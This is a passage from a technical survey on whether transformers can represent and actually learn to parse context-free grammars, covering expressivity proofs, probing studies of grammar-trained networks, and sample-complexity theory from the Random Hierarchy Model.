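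The soft-attention proof assumes that the weights stay the same size as strings get longer and that no step in the network magnifies small differences without limit. Neither proof gives the length at which a particular model will fail. As Hahn points out, for any maximum length there is a transformer that gets every string up to that length right, but it may need more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum increases.

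### Brackets with a depth limit

English sentences rarely nest clauses more than three levels deep. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) therefore limits the nesting of brackets to some depth D and presents two ways for a transformer to handle them.

The first uses hard attention and D + 1 layers. In each layer, the network compares every unmatched bracket with the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. If the two form a pair, the network marks both as matched, and later layers skip them. In "([])[]", the first layer matches both square pairs and the second matches the round pair. After D layers, every bracket in a correct string is matched, and the last layer checks for errors. Hahn's proof doesn't rule this out, because a long string whose first fifth consists of opening brackets would exceed the depth limit.

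The second construction predicts the next token with only two layers of soft attention. The first layer counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1 and averages these values over the tokens so far, which gives the current depth divided by the position. The network then converts this number into a code that depends only on the depth. In the second layer, the current position attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth code. After "([]" the depth is 1, and the last opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the only closing bracket allowed next is ")".

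The conversion relies on layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size. This step can magnify a difference of size 1/n into one that doesn't shrink with length, which Hahn's soft-attention proof assumes can't happen. Both constructions also need numbers with about log n bits to distinguish n positions.

Yao and colleagues then trained transformers on strings of up to 700 tokens, with eight bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. With two or more layers, the networks predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on new strings of the same lengths. On strings of 701 to 1,400 tokens, they stayed accurate when each position i was encoded as a single number proportional to i, as in the proof, but not with either of the two standard encodings. On Wikipedia text, however, a masked model with the single-number encoding had a higher validation loss (1.55) than one with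 a standard encoding (1.31).

*Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log n bits of precision can recognise Dyck languages of any depth, so the depth limit is not essential. Hahn's theorems are correct, but their conclusion about brackets depends on how Hahn idealises attention.

### Inside-outside, layer by layer

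An English sentence can have many parses, whereas a closing bracket has only one possible partner. Computing the exact probability of a word requires adding up the probabilities of all these parses. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer that does this by running the inside-outside algorithm on any sentence up to a fixed length of L tokens.

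The network processes spans from shortest to longest, one length per layer. When it reaches a given length, the vector at each position already holds the inside probabilities of all shorter spans that start or end there. For the span from token i to token j, the inside recursion combines the probabilities of shorter spans starting at i with those of shorter spans ending at j. An attention score can do this because it multiplies a vector from one position by a matrix and then by a vector from another position. A single head can therefore do the calculation for one hidden symbol, using a matrix that contains the rule probabilities.

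For the string "aaa" under the two-rule grammar from the first section, the first and third positions each hold 0.6 for the span "a" and 0.144 for "aa". With the doubling probability of 0.4 in the matrix, the score between these positions is 0.069, the inside probability of the whole string. The construction skips ordinary attention's step of rescaling the scores to add up to 1, because the scores are already the inside probabilities it needs. The remaining layers compute the outside probabilities, from long spans to short ones.

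Zhao and colleagues also prove that the inside-outside algorithm reaches the lowest possible loss for masked prediction on PCFG text, because the outside pass gives the exact probabilities for a missing token. This suggests why a network trained on masked prediction might learn to parse, but it doesn't show that a network with low loss must use this algorithm, since any other calculation that gives the same probabilities has the same loss. The theorem covers only masked models, and the paper leaves next-token models such as GPT for later work.

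The full construction requires an enormous network. Zhao and colleagues took a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with parse trees drawn by annotators. The grammar has about 1,600 hidden symbols, and the sentences average 25 tokens. The table compares the network this grammar requires with a reduced version and with BERT, a widely used masked model from Google.

| For 25-token sentences | Heads per layer | Numbers per vector | Layers |
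|---|---|---|---|
| Full construction | 1,600 | about 80,000 | about 50 |
| Reduced construction | 15 | 1,275 | 51 |
| BERT | 12 | 768 | 12 |

The reduction first limits the network to tracking the 20 most common phrase symbols and 45 word categories, then compresses the 20 phrase probabilities into 15 weighted combinations, with one attention head for each. F1, a standard parsing score, measures how well the phrases in the predicted trees match the annotators' phrases, with 100 for a perfect match. On Penn Treebank sentences, the exact algorithm scores 78.8 and the reduced one scores 71.3, while a rule that always branches to the right scores below 40. The reduced network is close to BERT in number of heads and within a factor of two in width, but it needs four times as many layers.

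To find out what trained networks do, Zhao and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, on sentences generated from the treebank grammar. Earlier critics had suggested that probes of BERT recover trees partly from the meanings of words. This PCFG generates words without regard to meaning, which removes most of those clues. On the grammar's sentences, a linear probe of the 12-layer network scored 71 at recovering trees, while the exact algorithm scored 82. The same kind of probe scored below 41 on the input vectors, before any attention.

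The networks had clearly computed something about the trees, but they can't have been implementing the construction as written. The probe scored 70 on a network with three layers. The construction handles one span length per layer, so three layers would reach spans of four tokens and leave no layers for the outside pass.

A second set of probes was trained to predict the probability that a span forms a phrase from the vectors at its two ends. For the 12-layer network, the correlation between a linear probe's output and the exact probability was 0.88 for two-token spans and 0.51 for ten-token spans. For a small neural network used as a probe, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.77. Zhao and colleagues also tested how much of the tree probes' accuracy came from the probes' own learning rather than the network's vectors, by training them to predict a random label for each word. At the ninth layer,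 the linear probe was right 80% of the time on the real task and 60% on the random one. The neural probe was right 81% and 69% of the time, so its slightly higher accuracy on trees is weak evidence about the network.

### Looping and padding

The construction above needs about two more layers for every extra token, while a real model has the same number of layers for every input. For some context-free languages, a fixed number is probably not enough. One example is the set of true formulas built from "true", "false", "and" and "or". Jerad and colleagues explain that evaluating these formulas is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with log n, where n is the input length. Fixed-depth transformers with log n bits of precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class solvable by constant-depth circuits. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no such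 transformer can recognise this language. Most researchers believe it is, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes this as an open problem.

Jerad and colleagues therefore let the transformer grow with its input in two ways, which *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) also studies. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly. A padded transformer has blank tokens after its input, each with a vector in which the network can store an intermediate result. The number of loops and blanks depends on the grammar. Leaving out constant factors, the table shows how they grow with the input length N, with the values for N = 100 in brackets.

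| Grammar | Padding tokens | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | N⁶ (1 trillion) | log N (7) |
| Unambiguous | N³ (1 million) | log² N (44) |
| Unambiguous, at most one hidden symbol on the right of each rule | N² (10,000) | log N (7) |

These figures assume that some attention heads can attend to tokens in both directions. If every head can attend only to earlier tokens, as in a next-token model, each padding figure in the proofs rises by a factor of N.

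Parsing with so few loops is difficult because parse trees can be very lopsided. If the two-rule grammar produces twenty a's by always doubling the rightmost S, the tree is twenty levels deep, and a parser that handles one level at a time needs twenty rounds. The parallel method instead cuts the tree near its middle. Camille Jordan proved in 1869 that every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces no larger than half the original.

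To check that symbol X generates a span, the method picks a shorter span inside it and a symbol Y. It then checks separately that Y generates the inner span and that X generates the outer span with Y in place of the inner one, which leaves a gap in the second tree. It splits both checks further in the same way. With the right splits, the pieces shrink so quickly that a string of 1,000 tokens takes about 22 rounds.

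The network can't determine the right cuts in advance, so it tries them all in parallel. A tree with a gap has two outer ends and two inner ends, which gives about N⁴ possibilities. Each can be cut at about N² inner spans, so there are about N⁶ combinations, and the padding provides space for all of them.

Unambiguous grammars allow a method that needs less computation, which Chytil and colleagues published in 1991. It keeps a list of confirmed pairs, each consisting of a hidden symbol and a span that it generates, beginning with single tokens. If a rule would build a longer pair from two shorter ones, and one of the shorter pairs is already on the list, the method links the longer pair to the other shorter pair, because confirming that shorter pair would also confirm the longer one. Any pair with a chain of links to a confirmed pair joins the list. In an unambiguous grammar, at most one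 chain connects any two pairs, so the network can check all the chains in about log N steps. The list is complete after about log N rounds of these checks. Each link involves only three positions (a start, an end and a cut), so N³ padding tokens are enough.

Jerad and colleagues also trained small transformers to recognise several languages, reporting the best accuracy from five runs. On formulas with each operator written after its operands, looping raised accuracy from 67% to 75%, and padding added nothing. This agrees with their proof that logarithmic looping alone is enough for such formulas. On mirror-image strings, looping and padding together raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. These gains are modest, but the padding grew only in proportion to N, far less than the general constructions require. The trained networks fell well short of what their architectures can provably do. Even on aⁿbⁿ,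 which a fixed-depth transformer can express, the ordinary network reached only 90%.

### Grammars of fixed depth

Another way to limit the number of layers is to limit the depth of the grammar. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) consider grammars in which every path from the start symbol to a token has exactly d steps and all the rules for a given hidden symbol have the same length. No symbol can contain another copy of itself, so the language is finite, though it can be very large.

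Their transformer has d attention blocks, one for each level of the tree, and a separate head for every possible tree shape. The shape determines the positions of the tokens that belong together, so the head can collect them regardless of what they are. A small network then looks up which hidden symbol produces that combination. After the last block, 5d + 7 further layers without attention work back down the tree to find which tokens could come next. The procedure resembles belief propagation on a known tree, but it tries all the shapes in parallel and computes only what is possible, not how probable it is.

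For a binary tree with ten levels and 1,024 tokens, this takes 10 attention blocks and 57 further layers, while Zhao and colleagues' construction would take 2,047 layers. The drawback is the number of shapes. The three-level grammar in Parley's experiments has 1,872, and adding a fourth level, with two or three children per node throughout, would raise that to about 6.6 billion. Nandakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't give tight bounds for complex corpora such as the Penn Treebank.

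The theorem also sets a weaker standard than the experiments do, because it guarantees only that forbidden tokens get almost no probability. A network that gave all permitted tokens equal probability would satisfy it, even if its KL divergence from the grammar were large. The construction stores each hidden symbol where a linear probe could read it, which is consistent with Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's success in probing trained networks for these symbols.

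### Fixed depth and intermediate steps

Most chatbots run on models with a fixed number of layers and far fewer than a trillion padding tokens, but they can write out intermediate steps before answering. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers, so a longer answer allows more sequential computation. Hahn notes a 2019 proof by Pérez and colleagues that a hard-attention transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how many tokens it can write. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) makes a related connection between loops and the repeated passes some models use to fill in masked tokens.

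A model that has to judge whether a 100-token string is grammatical could, in principle, write out a table of all 5,050 spans first. In the usual next-token experiment with a grammar, the network can't do this because each token it produces has to be the next token of the sentence. It has a single pass through its layers to work out each prediction. But the sentences in these experiments have a maximum length, and Hahn's limits apply only as length grows without bound. The proofs don't establish whether these networks learn to parse in training.

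## Opening up trained models: do they parse?

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained networks like GPT-2 on grammars they had designed and measured how well the networks learned them. They then found many traces of the parse trees in the activations and attention weights, and concluded that the networks parse by a form of dynamic programming, the method behind the inside algorithm. The traces are clear, but a network computing something else could produce the same traces.

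### Grammars with heavy local ambiguity

The main grammars, called cfg3, arrange their symbols in seven levels. The top level contains only the start symbol, and each of the other six contains three symbols. The bottom three symbols are the tokens 1, 2 and 3. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down, and a symbol's rules are all equally likely. In cfg3f, the hardest version, each symbol above the bottom level has three or four rules, so the grammar has at most 64 rules.

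These few rules generate long strings. If each rule produced 2.5 symbols on average, six rounds of expansion would yield 2.5⁶, or about 244, tokens. The median length in cfg3f is 247 tokens, and the maximum is 729. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the grammar probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings. But there are more than 10¹⁴⁰ possible strings of 300 tokens, so a network has essentially no chance of producing a valid one by luck.

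The strings are locally ambiguous because they use only three tokens. In one of the grammars, the hidden symbol 7 can expand to 3 1 2, but those three tokens don't always come from a 7. If 8 expands to 3 3 1 and the 7 after it expands to 2 2 1, they give 3 3 1 2 2 1, which contains 3 1 2 with a phrase boundary between the 1 and the 2. If 9 expands to 3 3 and the 8 after it expands to 1 2, they give 3 3 1 2, where the boundary is between the 3 and the 1. A parser that groups tokens as soon as they match a rule will often be wrong. It has to check which grouping fits the larger phrases, and those are ambiguous for the same reason.

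A grammar with more symbols can therefore be easier to learn. Two of the grammars have up to 81 symbols on a level, which makes accidental matches rarer, and the networks learned them more easily than cfg3f.

English grammar was also an easier test than the cfg3 grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li tried a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, with sentences averaging 28 tokens. A network with about 100,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) learned it well, while the cfg3 grammars needed about 100 million. That was barely enough for cfg3f, which smaller versions of GPT-2 failed to learn. The harder grammars are better for studying how a network parses, but reading English may not require everything a network must learn for cfg3f.

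### How well the networks learned

Most of the networks had the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 86 million parameters. Each trained on 4.9 billion newly generated tokens, or roughly 20 million strings. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a fixed training set of 100 million tokens and reached similar conclusions. They trained each network only once, so their results don't show how much networks vary from run to run.

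The networks differ mainly in how they represent position. The original GPT-2 has a separate vector for each absolute position in the input, such as the 57th. A second version adjusts the attention between two tokens according to the distance between them. A third uses rotary positions, which rotate each token's vector by an angle that grows with its position, so that attention again depends on distance.

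To test a network, Allen-Zhu and Li gave it the first 50 tokens of a new string, or no tokens, and let it generate the rest by sampling from its own predictions. A dynamic program then checked whether the whole string obeyed the grammar. The test is demanding because a single wrong token can make a string invalid. A network that made one error per 1,000 tokens on average would generate 200 tokens without an error only 82% of the time.

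The networks with relative or rotary positions completed strings almost perfectly, even for the hardest grammars. The original GPT-2 did well on the easier grammars but did not learn cfg3f properly. GPT-2's attention also came to depend mainly on the distance between tokens, although it had only absolute positions. This suggests that the task requires information about distance, and that a network does better if its architecture supplies that information directly.

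A network could pass this test by repeating a small set of safe patterns, so Allen-Zhu and Li generated 20,000 strings from each network and looked for repeats. Such a sample contains about 200 million pairs. If a network could produce only 10 million different strings, about 20 pairs would match. If no pairs match, the network can probably produce hundreds of millions of different strings or more, which is more than its number of parameters.

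They made the same comparison for sequences of hidden symbols, because a network could reuse one sequence and vary only the tokens beneath it. They found no sign of such reuse for cfg3f. Starting from the top symbol, the networks produced at least hundreds of millions of different sequences by the fifth level.

A network can generate valid and varied strings but still give them the wrong probabilities, so Allen-Zhu and Li also calculated the exact probability of every possible next token under the grammar and measured the KL divergence between those probabilities and the network's. On the harder grammars, the networks with relative or rotary positions again came closer to the true distribution than the original GPT-2 did.

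### Reading hidden symbols from the activations

Accurate predictions don't show that a network has worked out the parse tree, so Allen-Zhu and Li used a linear probe on the last layer to look for the tree. For each token, the probe had to identify the hidden symbol above it at every level of the tree.

The vector at the token itself often can't contain the answer. A next-token network has seen nothing to the right, and the first token of a phrase may not reveal what the rest will be. The probe therefore combines the vectors at all positions in the string. With 300 positions and 768 numbers at each, an ordinary linear probe would have 230,400 inputs, which would take a huge amount of data to fit. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the problem by using 16 linear maps that every position shares:

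score for position i = Σ over maps r and positions k of w_r(i, k) × f_r(E_k)

Here E_k is the network's vector at position k, and the map f_r converts it into a score for each hidden symbol. The weight w_r(i, k) sets how much position k counts when the probe identifies the symbols above position i. These weights resemble attention weights but depend only on the positions, not the tokens. The probe's output is still a linear function of the activations.

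The table gives the probe's accuracy on cfg3f as a percentage. Level 6 is directly above the tokens, and level 2 is directly below the start symbol. DeBERTa is a masked model, a variant of BERT that uses relative positions. The untrained network has random weights.

| Network | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, absolute positions | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
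| GPT-2, relative positions | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| GPT-2, rotary positions | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| Untrained network | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

With three symbols on each level, random guessing would score about 33%, but the probe scores 68.6% at level 2 on the untrained network. This is probably because random layers preserve a lot of information about the tokens, and the probe had about 1.8 million training examples from which to learn which tokens go with which symbols. Position probably helps too, because a string has only two or three symbols at level 2, and they come from one of the start symbol's few rules. On cfg3h, a somewhat easier grammar, the untrained network reached 92.8% at this level, so high accuracy near the top of the tree can be very weak evidence that a model learned to parse during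 training.

A fairer measure is the share of the untrained network's errors that training removes. At level 2 on cfg3f, this is 79% for relative positions, 55% for absolute positions and 28% for DeBERTa. At level 4, where the untrained network does worst, it is about 90% for all three. The strongest evidence that the networks learned the tree therefore comes from the middle levels.

DeBERTa is slightly better than the next-token networks at levels 5 and 4, then falls behind. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a masked model can usually fill in a missing token from about 20 neighbouring tokens, so it rarely needs to identify larger phrases. The phrase lengths fit this explanation. At two and a half symbols per rule, a level-4 phrase has about 16 tokens and a level-3 phrase about 39, and DeBERTa's accuracy drops sharply between those two levels. Zhao and colleagues had more success with masked models,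 but on much shorter sentences.

In English, parsing also involves sorting words into classes such as nouns and verbs. Allen-Zhu and Li added this step by replacing each token with a random word from one of three lists. The lists had 300 words in all, and some words were on more than one list. The networks learned these grammars very well too. The vectors for words from the same list ended up close together, so the sorting begins before the first attention layer.

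### Where phrases end

A second version of the probe could read only the vector at a single position, or at that position and its immediate neighbours. At the last token of a phrase in the next-token networks, it could identify the phrase's hidden symbol almost as well as the first version, but it could not do this for the larger phrases in DeBERTa.

The end of a phrase is the natural place for a next-token network to keep this information, because the network hasn't read the whole phrase until then. In "astronomers saw stars with ears", the words up to "stars" don't determine whether the noun phrase is "stars" or "stars with ears".

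To use this information, the network also has to detect where a phrase ends. Another probe predicted whether each token ended a phrase. For level-5 phrases in cfg3f, it was right 98.8% of the time on the network with relative positions and 85.6% on the untrained one. The figures for level-2 phrases, 99.8% and 99.4%, are almost uninformative, because only two or three tokens in a typical string end such a phrase and a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about 99% of the time.

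The networks identify small phrases in their early layers and larger ones only in deeper layers. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, found the same progression in their own grammar-trained transformers, where early layers collect local patterns and later ones combine them into a summary of the wider context. We would expect this order if a network builds larger phrases from smaller ones, since each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed.

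### Attention from one phrase end to another

A network that builds phrases in this way has to use attention to combine information from different positions, so Allen-Zhu and Li examined which tokens attend to which.

Distance has the largest effect on attention. Some heads attend mostly to the last few tokens, while others attend to tokens much further back. To remove this effect, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated each head's average attention at every distance and subtracted it. Suppose a head gives 2% of its attention, on average, to the token 40 places back, but 5% when that token ends a phrase. Distance can't explain the extra three percentage points.

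The remaining attention was higher for tokens at the ends of phrases and dropped sharply one position away. It was strongest when both tokens ended phrases, and stronger between neighbouring phrase ends than between ones further apart. The same pattern appeared between phrases at different levels of the tree.

### The case for dynamic programming

Allen-Zhu and Li compare these findings with what a parser has to do. Suppose a grammar has the rule A → B C, a B-phrase ends at position i, and a C-phrase runs from position i+1 to position j. A dynamic program looks up these two phrases in its table and adds an A-phrase that covers both.

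The probes find B near position i and C near position j. They also find A near j, because the larger phrase ends there too. To work out A, the network has to carry information about B from i to j. Positions i and j are neighbouring phrase ends on the same level, one of the combinations that receive extra attention.

Predicting the next token takes a second calculation, of what could follow the tokens so far. In the English grammar from the first section, a verb phrase can begin after "astronomers" and can consist of a verb and a noun phrase, so a noun phrase can come after the verb "saw". To calculate this at "saw", the network has to look back to "astronomers", where it could already determine that a verb phrase might follow. The two positions can end phrases at different levels, and these pairs also receive extra attention. To calculate exact probabilities, the network would need to look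 back to the same places but combine numbers instead of yes-or-no answers.

Versions of such a program can differ in the order they fill in the table, which unneeded entries they skip, and how they split rules with three symbols into pairs. Allen-Zhu and Li say that identifying the version a network uses is nearly impossible, so they looked for features that all versions share. They took these features as strong evidence that the networks largely imitate dynamic programming. In the abstract of the journal version, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) claim somewhat less, writing that attention patterns "align closely with the information flow" of such algorithms.

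### Missing evidence about rejected parses

The probes test only for phrases that belong to the correct tree. A string of 247 tokens has 30,628 spans. If rules average two and a half symbols each, about 164 of those spans are phrases in the tree. Allen-Zhu and Li call the entries for these phrases the backbone of the parsing table and point out that they are enough to verify that the string is grammatical.

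But a left-to-right parser can't determine in advance which entries those will be. When it reaches 3 1 2, it has to record that the tokens could be a 7 and keep the alternatives until later tokens distinguish between them. Parsers use dynamic programming on ambiguous grammars to keep track of these competing parses. A probe for the correct symbol doesn't test whether the network also keeps the alternatives. Zhao and colleagues' probes for span probabilities came closer to testing this, but only in masked models.

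Transformers also appear to handle ambiguity worse than an exact parser does. In one experiment, transformers trained to output the highest-scoring parse under randomly generated PCFGs did worse on more ambiguous grammars. An exact algorithm always finds the highest-scoring parse, however many possible parses there are. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks were trained to predict the next token instead, so this result doesn't show how they work. But it suggests that training on a parsing task doesn't reliably produce the general algorithm.

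### Can attention patterns identify the algorithm?

Allen-Zhu and Li's own results give a reason for caution about attention. They trained one network whose attention never changes. The eight heads in each layer average the last 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on up to 255 tokens with equal weights, so the network can't single out phrase ends. The linear probe still identified hidden symbols as accurately in this network as in the one with relative positions, scoring 93.5% at level 2 for both.

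The fixed-attention network also generated strings better than the original GPT-2, though not as well as the network with relative positions. Attention to phrase ends therefore seems to help, but a network doesn't need it to make the hidden symbols readable. This means the attention pattern and the stored symbols are less closely connected than one would expect from the argument for dynamic programming. Dynamic programming is still possible, because an average over a window contains information from the phrase ends inside it, and later steps in each layer could extract that information.

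Fixed attention works much worse on ordinary text, so its success on cfg3 depends on the artificial setting. One reason may be that all cfg3 phrases on the same level have similar lengths, which makes distance a good guide to structure. In English, by contrast, a noun phrase can be one word or twenty.

A 2023 study of Dyck languages with limited nesting shows more generally that a network can track nesting even when its attention pattern shows no sign of it. The network can attend equally to every bracket, rather than to the last open bracket as in the construction by Yao and colleagues. Suppose each opening bracket adds 1 to a counter for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1. After "([]", the square brackets cancel and only the counter for a round bracket at depth 1 is above zero, so the next closing bracket must be ")". With two bracket types and a maximum depth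 of three, six counters are enough.

The study proved that a network can solve the task even when a layer's attention looks almost random, as long as matching brackets cancel in roughly this way. In the experiments, networks with ordinary training also reached very different solutions. The same problem affects attempts to understand a network by examining one weight matrix at a time. How orderly an attention pattern looks is therefore weak evidence of whether the network uses a particular algorithm.

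Allen-Zhu and Li have stronger evidence than a single attention map, because their probes and attention patterns agree about where information is and where it needs to go. But they trained each network only once, which matters more because networks in the bracket experiments reached a variety of solutions. A second run might have produced equally good predictions with different attention patterns.

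### A shorter computation on fixed trees

*A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two algorithms for trees of fixed shape that store the same symbols but make predictions differently. The longer one is belief propagation, which makes a pass up the tree and then a pass down.

Suppose every tree has four levels of rules, two children per symbol and 16 tokens, and the network has read the first seven tokens. On the way up the tree, belief propagation identifies the symbol above tokens 1 to 4 and the one above tokens 5 and 6. On the way down, it calculates probabilities for the symbol above tokens 1 to 8, then the one above tokens 5 to 8, then the one above tokens 7 and 8, and finally token 8.

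Zhou, Wang and Yang's shorter algorithm goes up the tree in the same way but replaces the downward pass with one step. The transformer's last block converts token 7 and the two symbols from the upward pass directly into probabilities for token 8. For a tree with L levels of rules, the shorter algorithm takes L + 1 steps and belief propagation takes 2L − 1. That is 5 steps against 7 for the tree above, and 11 against 19 for a tree with ten levels. Zhou, Wang and Yang found that the predictions and activations of trained transformers closely resembled those of their construction.

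A probe for the symbols of completed phrases would succeed with either algorithm, because both have the same upward pass. To tell the algorithms apart, we would need to probe for the intermediate results of the downward pass, such as the probabilities for the symbol above tokens 5 to 8 before the network has read token 8.

Doshi and colleagues found signs of both algorithms in transformers with the same design. They trained eight-layer networks on two artificial languages that share the upper rules of a fixed tree but have different lower rules. They compared the networks' vectors for pairs of sentences that have the same upper tree and so serve as translations of each other. If a network uses belief propagation, the vectors should be most alike in the middle layers, where the network has reached the shared symbols but has not started to choose a token. If it uses the shorter method, they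 should be most alike just before the last layer.

The networks fitted the shorter method when each training sentence was entirely in one language, but fitted belief propagation when Doshi and colleagues switched a tenth of the language-specific phrases into the other language. The researchers suggest that mixed sentences require a network to determine which language's rules apply to each phrase, which favours an explicit downward pass. The amount of training data also affected which algorithm the networks fitted.

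The shorter method works only if the shape of the tree is known in advance. In the example, the last block relies on tokens 1 to 4 forming a phrase. This isn't possible in general for cfg3, where phrases vary in length, or for English. When Doshi and colleagues allowed each symbol to have either two or three children, the vectors for translated sentences were most alike in the middle layers, as belief propagation predicts. They expect natural language to favour the longer method for this reason. So the shorter method probably doesn't explain Allen-Zhu and Li's results, but it does show that finding the right symbols inside a network isn't enough to establish how the network uses them.

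### Changing the network instead of observing it

A causal intervention changes something in a system and measures the effect. One kind changes the training data. Garnier-Brun and colleagues removed statistical links above a chosen level of the tree, trained transformers with different cut-off levels, and compared their attention maps. The maps, together with probes of the different layers, showed that the networks reconstruct links over longer and longer distances, one level of the tree at a time. This is good evidence that the structure of the data shapes the attention patterns, but it doesn't show whether a trained network relies on any particular activation.

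For that, researchers have to change the activations or attention of the trained network itself. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) does this in a related setting, using causal interventions to study how different kinds of network recall information from earlier in the input. One of its tasks uses documents generated from a PCFG in which every rule produces exactly one token, at either the start or the end of the phrase, along with any number of hidden symbols. The task tests recall in hierarchical text, so it doesn't directly address how a network chooses between rival parses.

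The probes on cfg3 suggest a more direct experiment. A researcher could take a network that has just reached the end of a 7-phrase and alter the vector at that position so that the probe reads an 8. The grammar gives the exact next-token probabilities for both cases. If the network uses the stored symbol, its predictions should move from the probabilities for a 7 to those for an 8. If they stay the same, the network is probably basing its predictions on other information.

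A similar experiment could test the role of attention. After training, it would block attention from one phrase end to the previous one, then compare the drop in performance with the drop from blocking attention to an ordinary token at the same distance. This would show how much the trained network depends on attention between phrase ends. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with fixed attention doesn't settle this, because that network could have learned another method during training.

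## How many examples it takes: theory from random grammars

Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network on roughly 20 million strings, but their results don't show how many strings a network needs before it can find the hidden symbols. For most grammars, nobody knows how to calculate this number. The Random Hierarchy Model (RHM) has random rules and a fixed tree shape, which make it simple enough for the calculation. Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and three colleagues introduced it in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) to study classification, where a network has to name the symbol at the top of the tree. Cagnetta and Wyart then calculated how much data a network needs to predict a token in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024).

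### The Random Hierarchy Model

An RHM has four parameters. The depth L is the number of levels of rules. Every rule replaces one symbol with s symbols from the level below, so every sentence has s^L tokens. Each level has its own vocabulary of v symbols, and each hidden symbol has m equally likely rules.

The experimenter draws each grammar's rules at random, except that no two hidden symbols on a level can produce the same string of s symbols. Anyone who knows the rules can therefore work out the parent of any group of s symbols. The grammar is unambiguous, and no symbol can contain another copy of itself.

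One grammar that Cagnetta and Wyart tested has v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, so its sentences are eight tokens long. There are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs of symbols at each level, and the rules use 32 × 8 = 256 of them. The grammatical share, f = m/v^(s−1), is therefore one quarter. Generating a sentence takes one choice of top symbol and seven choices of rule, so the grammar has 32 × 8⁷, or about 67 million, equally likely sentences.

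The network has to predict the last token from the other seven. A model that only counts how often each string occurs would need to see most of the 67 million sentences, but one that finds the hidden symbols can learn the task from far fewer.

### Correlations between tokens

The information about hidden symbols comes from correlations. The correlation between value a of some earlier token and value b of the last token is

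C(a, b) = P(a and b together) − P(a) × P(b)

C is zero if the two tokens are independent. Cagnetta and Wyart measure its typical size by its root mean square over all pairs of values.

Tokens 7 and 8 have the same parent, so they always form one of the 256 grammatical pairs, and their correlation is strong. Tokens 5 and 6 share only a grandparent with token 8. Tokens 1 to 4 share only the symbol at the top. If l is the level of the lowest symbol above both tokens, counting up from the tokens, the typical correlation is about

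√[(1 − f) / (v³ m^(2l−1))]

Each extra level adds a random choice among m rules on both branches, which reduces the correlation by a factor of m. In the example, it falls from 0.0017 at level 1 to 0.00021 at level 2 and 0.000026 at level 3. If every pair were grammatical, f would be 1 and there would be no correlations.

A learner has to estimate these correlations from a finite number of sentences, P, and its estimates have a typical error of 1/√(v²P). With 1,000 sentences, the error is about 0.001, which is small enough to detect the correlation between tokens 7 and 8 but too large to detect any of the others. Only one of the seven tokens of context is therefore useful to the learner. Cagnetta and Wyart describe this usable context as an effective context window, which grows with the training set.

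A correlation becomes visible when it is as large as the error. Setting the two equal gives the number of examples needed for level l:

P_l = v m^(2l−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

Apart from the denominator, this is the number of ways to generate two tokens that meet at level l. There are v choices for the symbol where they meet, m for its rule, and m² for the rules on the two branches at each level below. The table compares P_l with the number of different strings that a counting model would have to learn.

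| Level | Useful context | Examples needed | Distinct strings, including the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 token | 341 | 256 |
| 2 | 3 tokens | about 21,800 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 7 tokens | about 1.4 million | about 67 million |

The hidden symbols do not reduce the number of examples needed at the first two levels, but at the third they reduce it by a factor of nearly 50. With a fourth level, the grammar would have about 10¹⁵ sentences, but P₄ would be only 89 million. For this grammar, doubling the useful context multiplies P_l by 64 but roughly squares the number of distinct strings.

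### From correlations to hidden symbols

To learn from only P_l examples, a learner has to use the correlations to reconstruct the hidden symbols. For example, the parent of tokens 5 and 6 has eight rules, each producing a different pair. Once we know the parent, token 8 doesn't depend on which rule was used, so all eight pairs have exactly the same correlations with token 8.

The learner can use this to find the parent without seeing it. For each of the 256 grammatical pairs, it lists the correlations with the 32 possible last tokens, then groups the pairs whose lists match. This produces 32 groups of eight pairs, one for each hidden symbol.

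The lists become accurate enough at about P₂ examples. A particular pair occurs less often than a particular token, so its correlations are weaker by a factor of √m, but the sampling error shrinks by the same factor.

At about P₃ examples, the learner can do the same for tokens 1 and 2 and for tokens 3 and 4. It then has two hidden symbols in place of four tokens and can group pairs of hidden symbols by their correlations with token 8. This second round needs no extra data, because hidden symbols are closer to token 8 in the tree than the tokens below them and so correlate with it more strongly.

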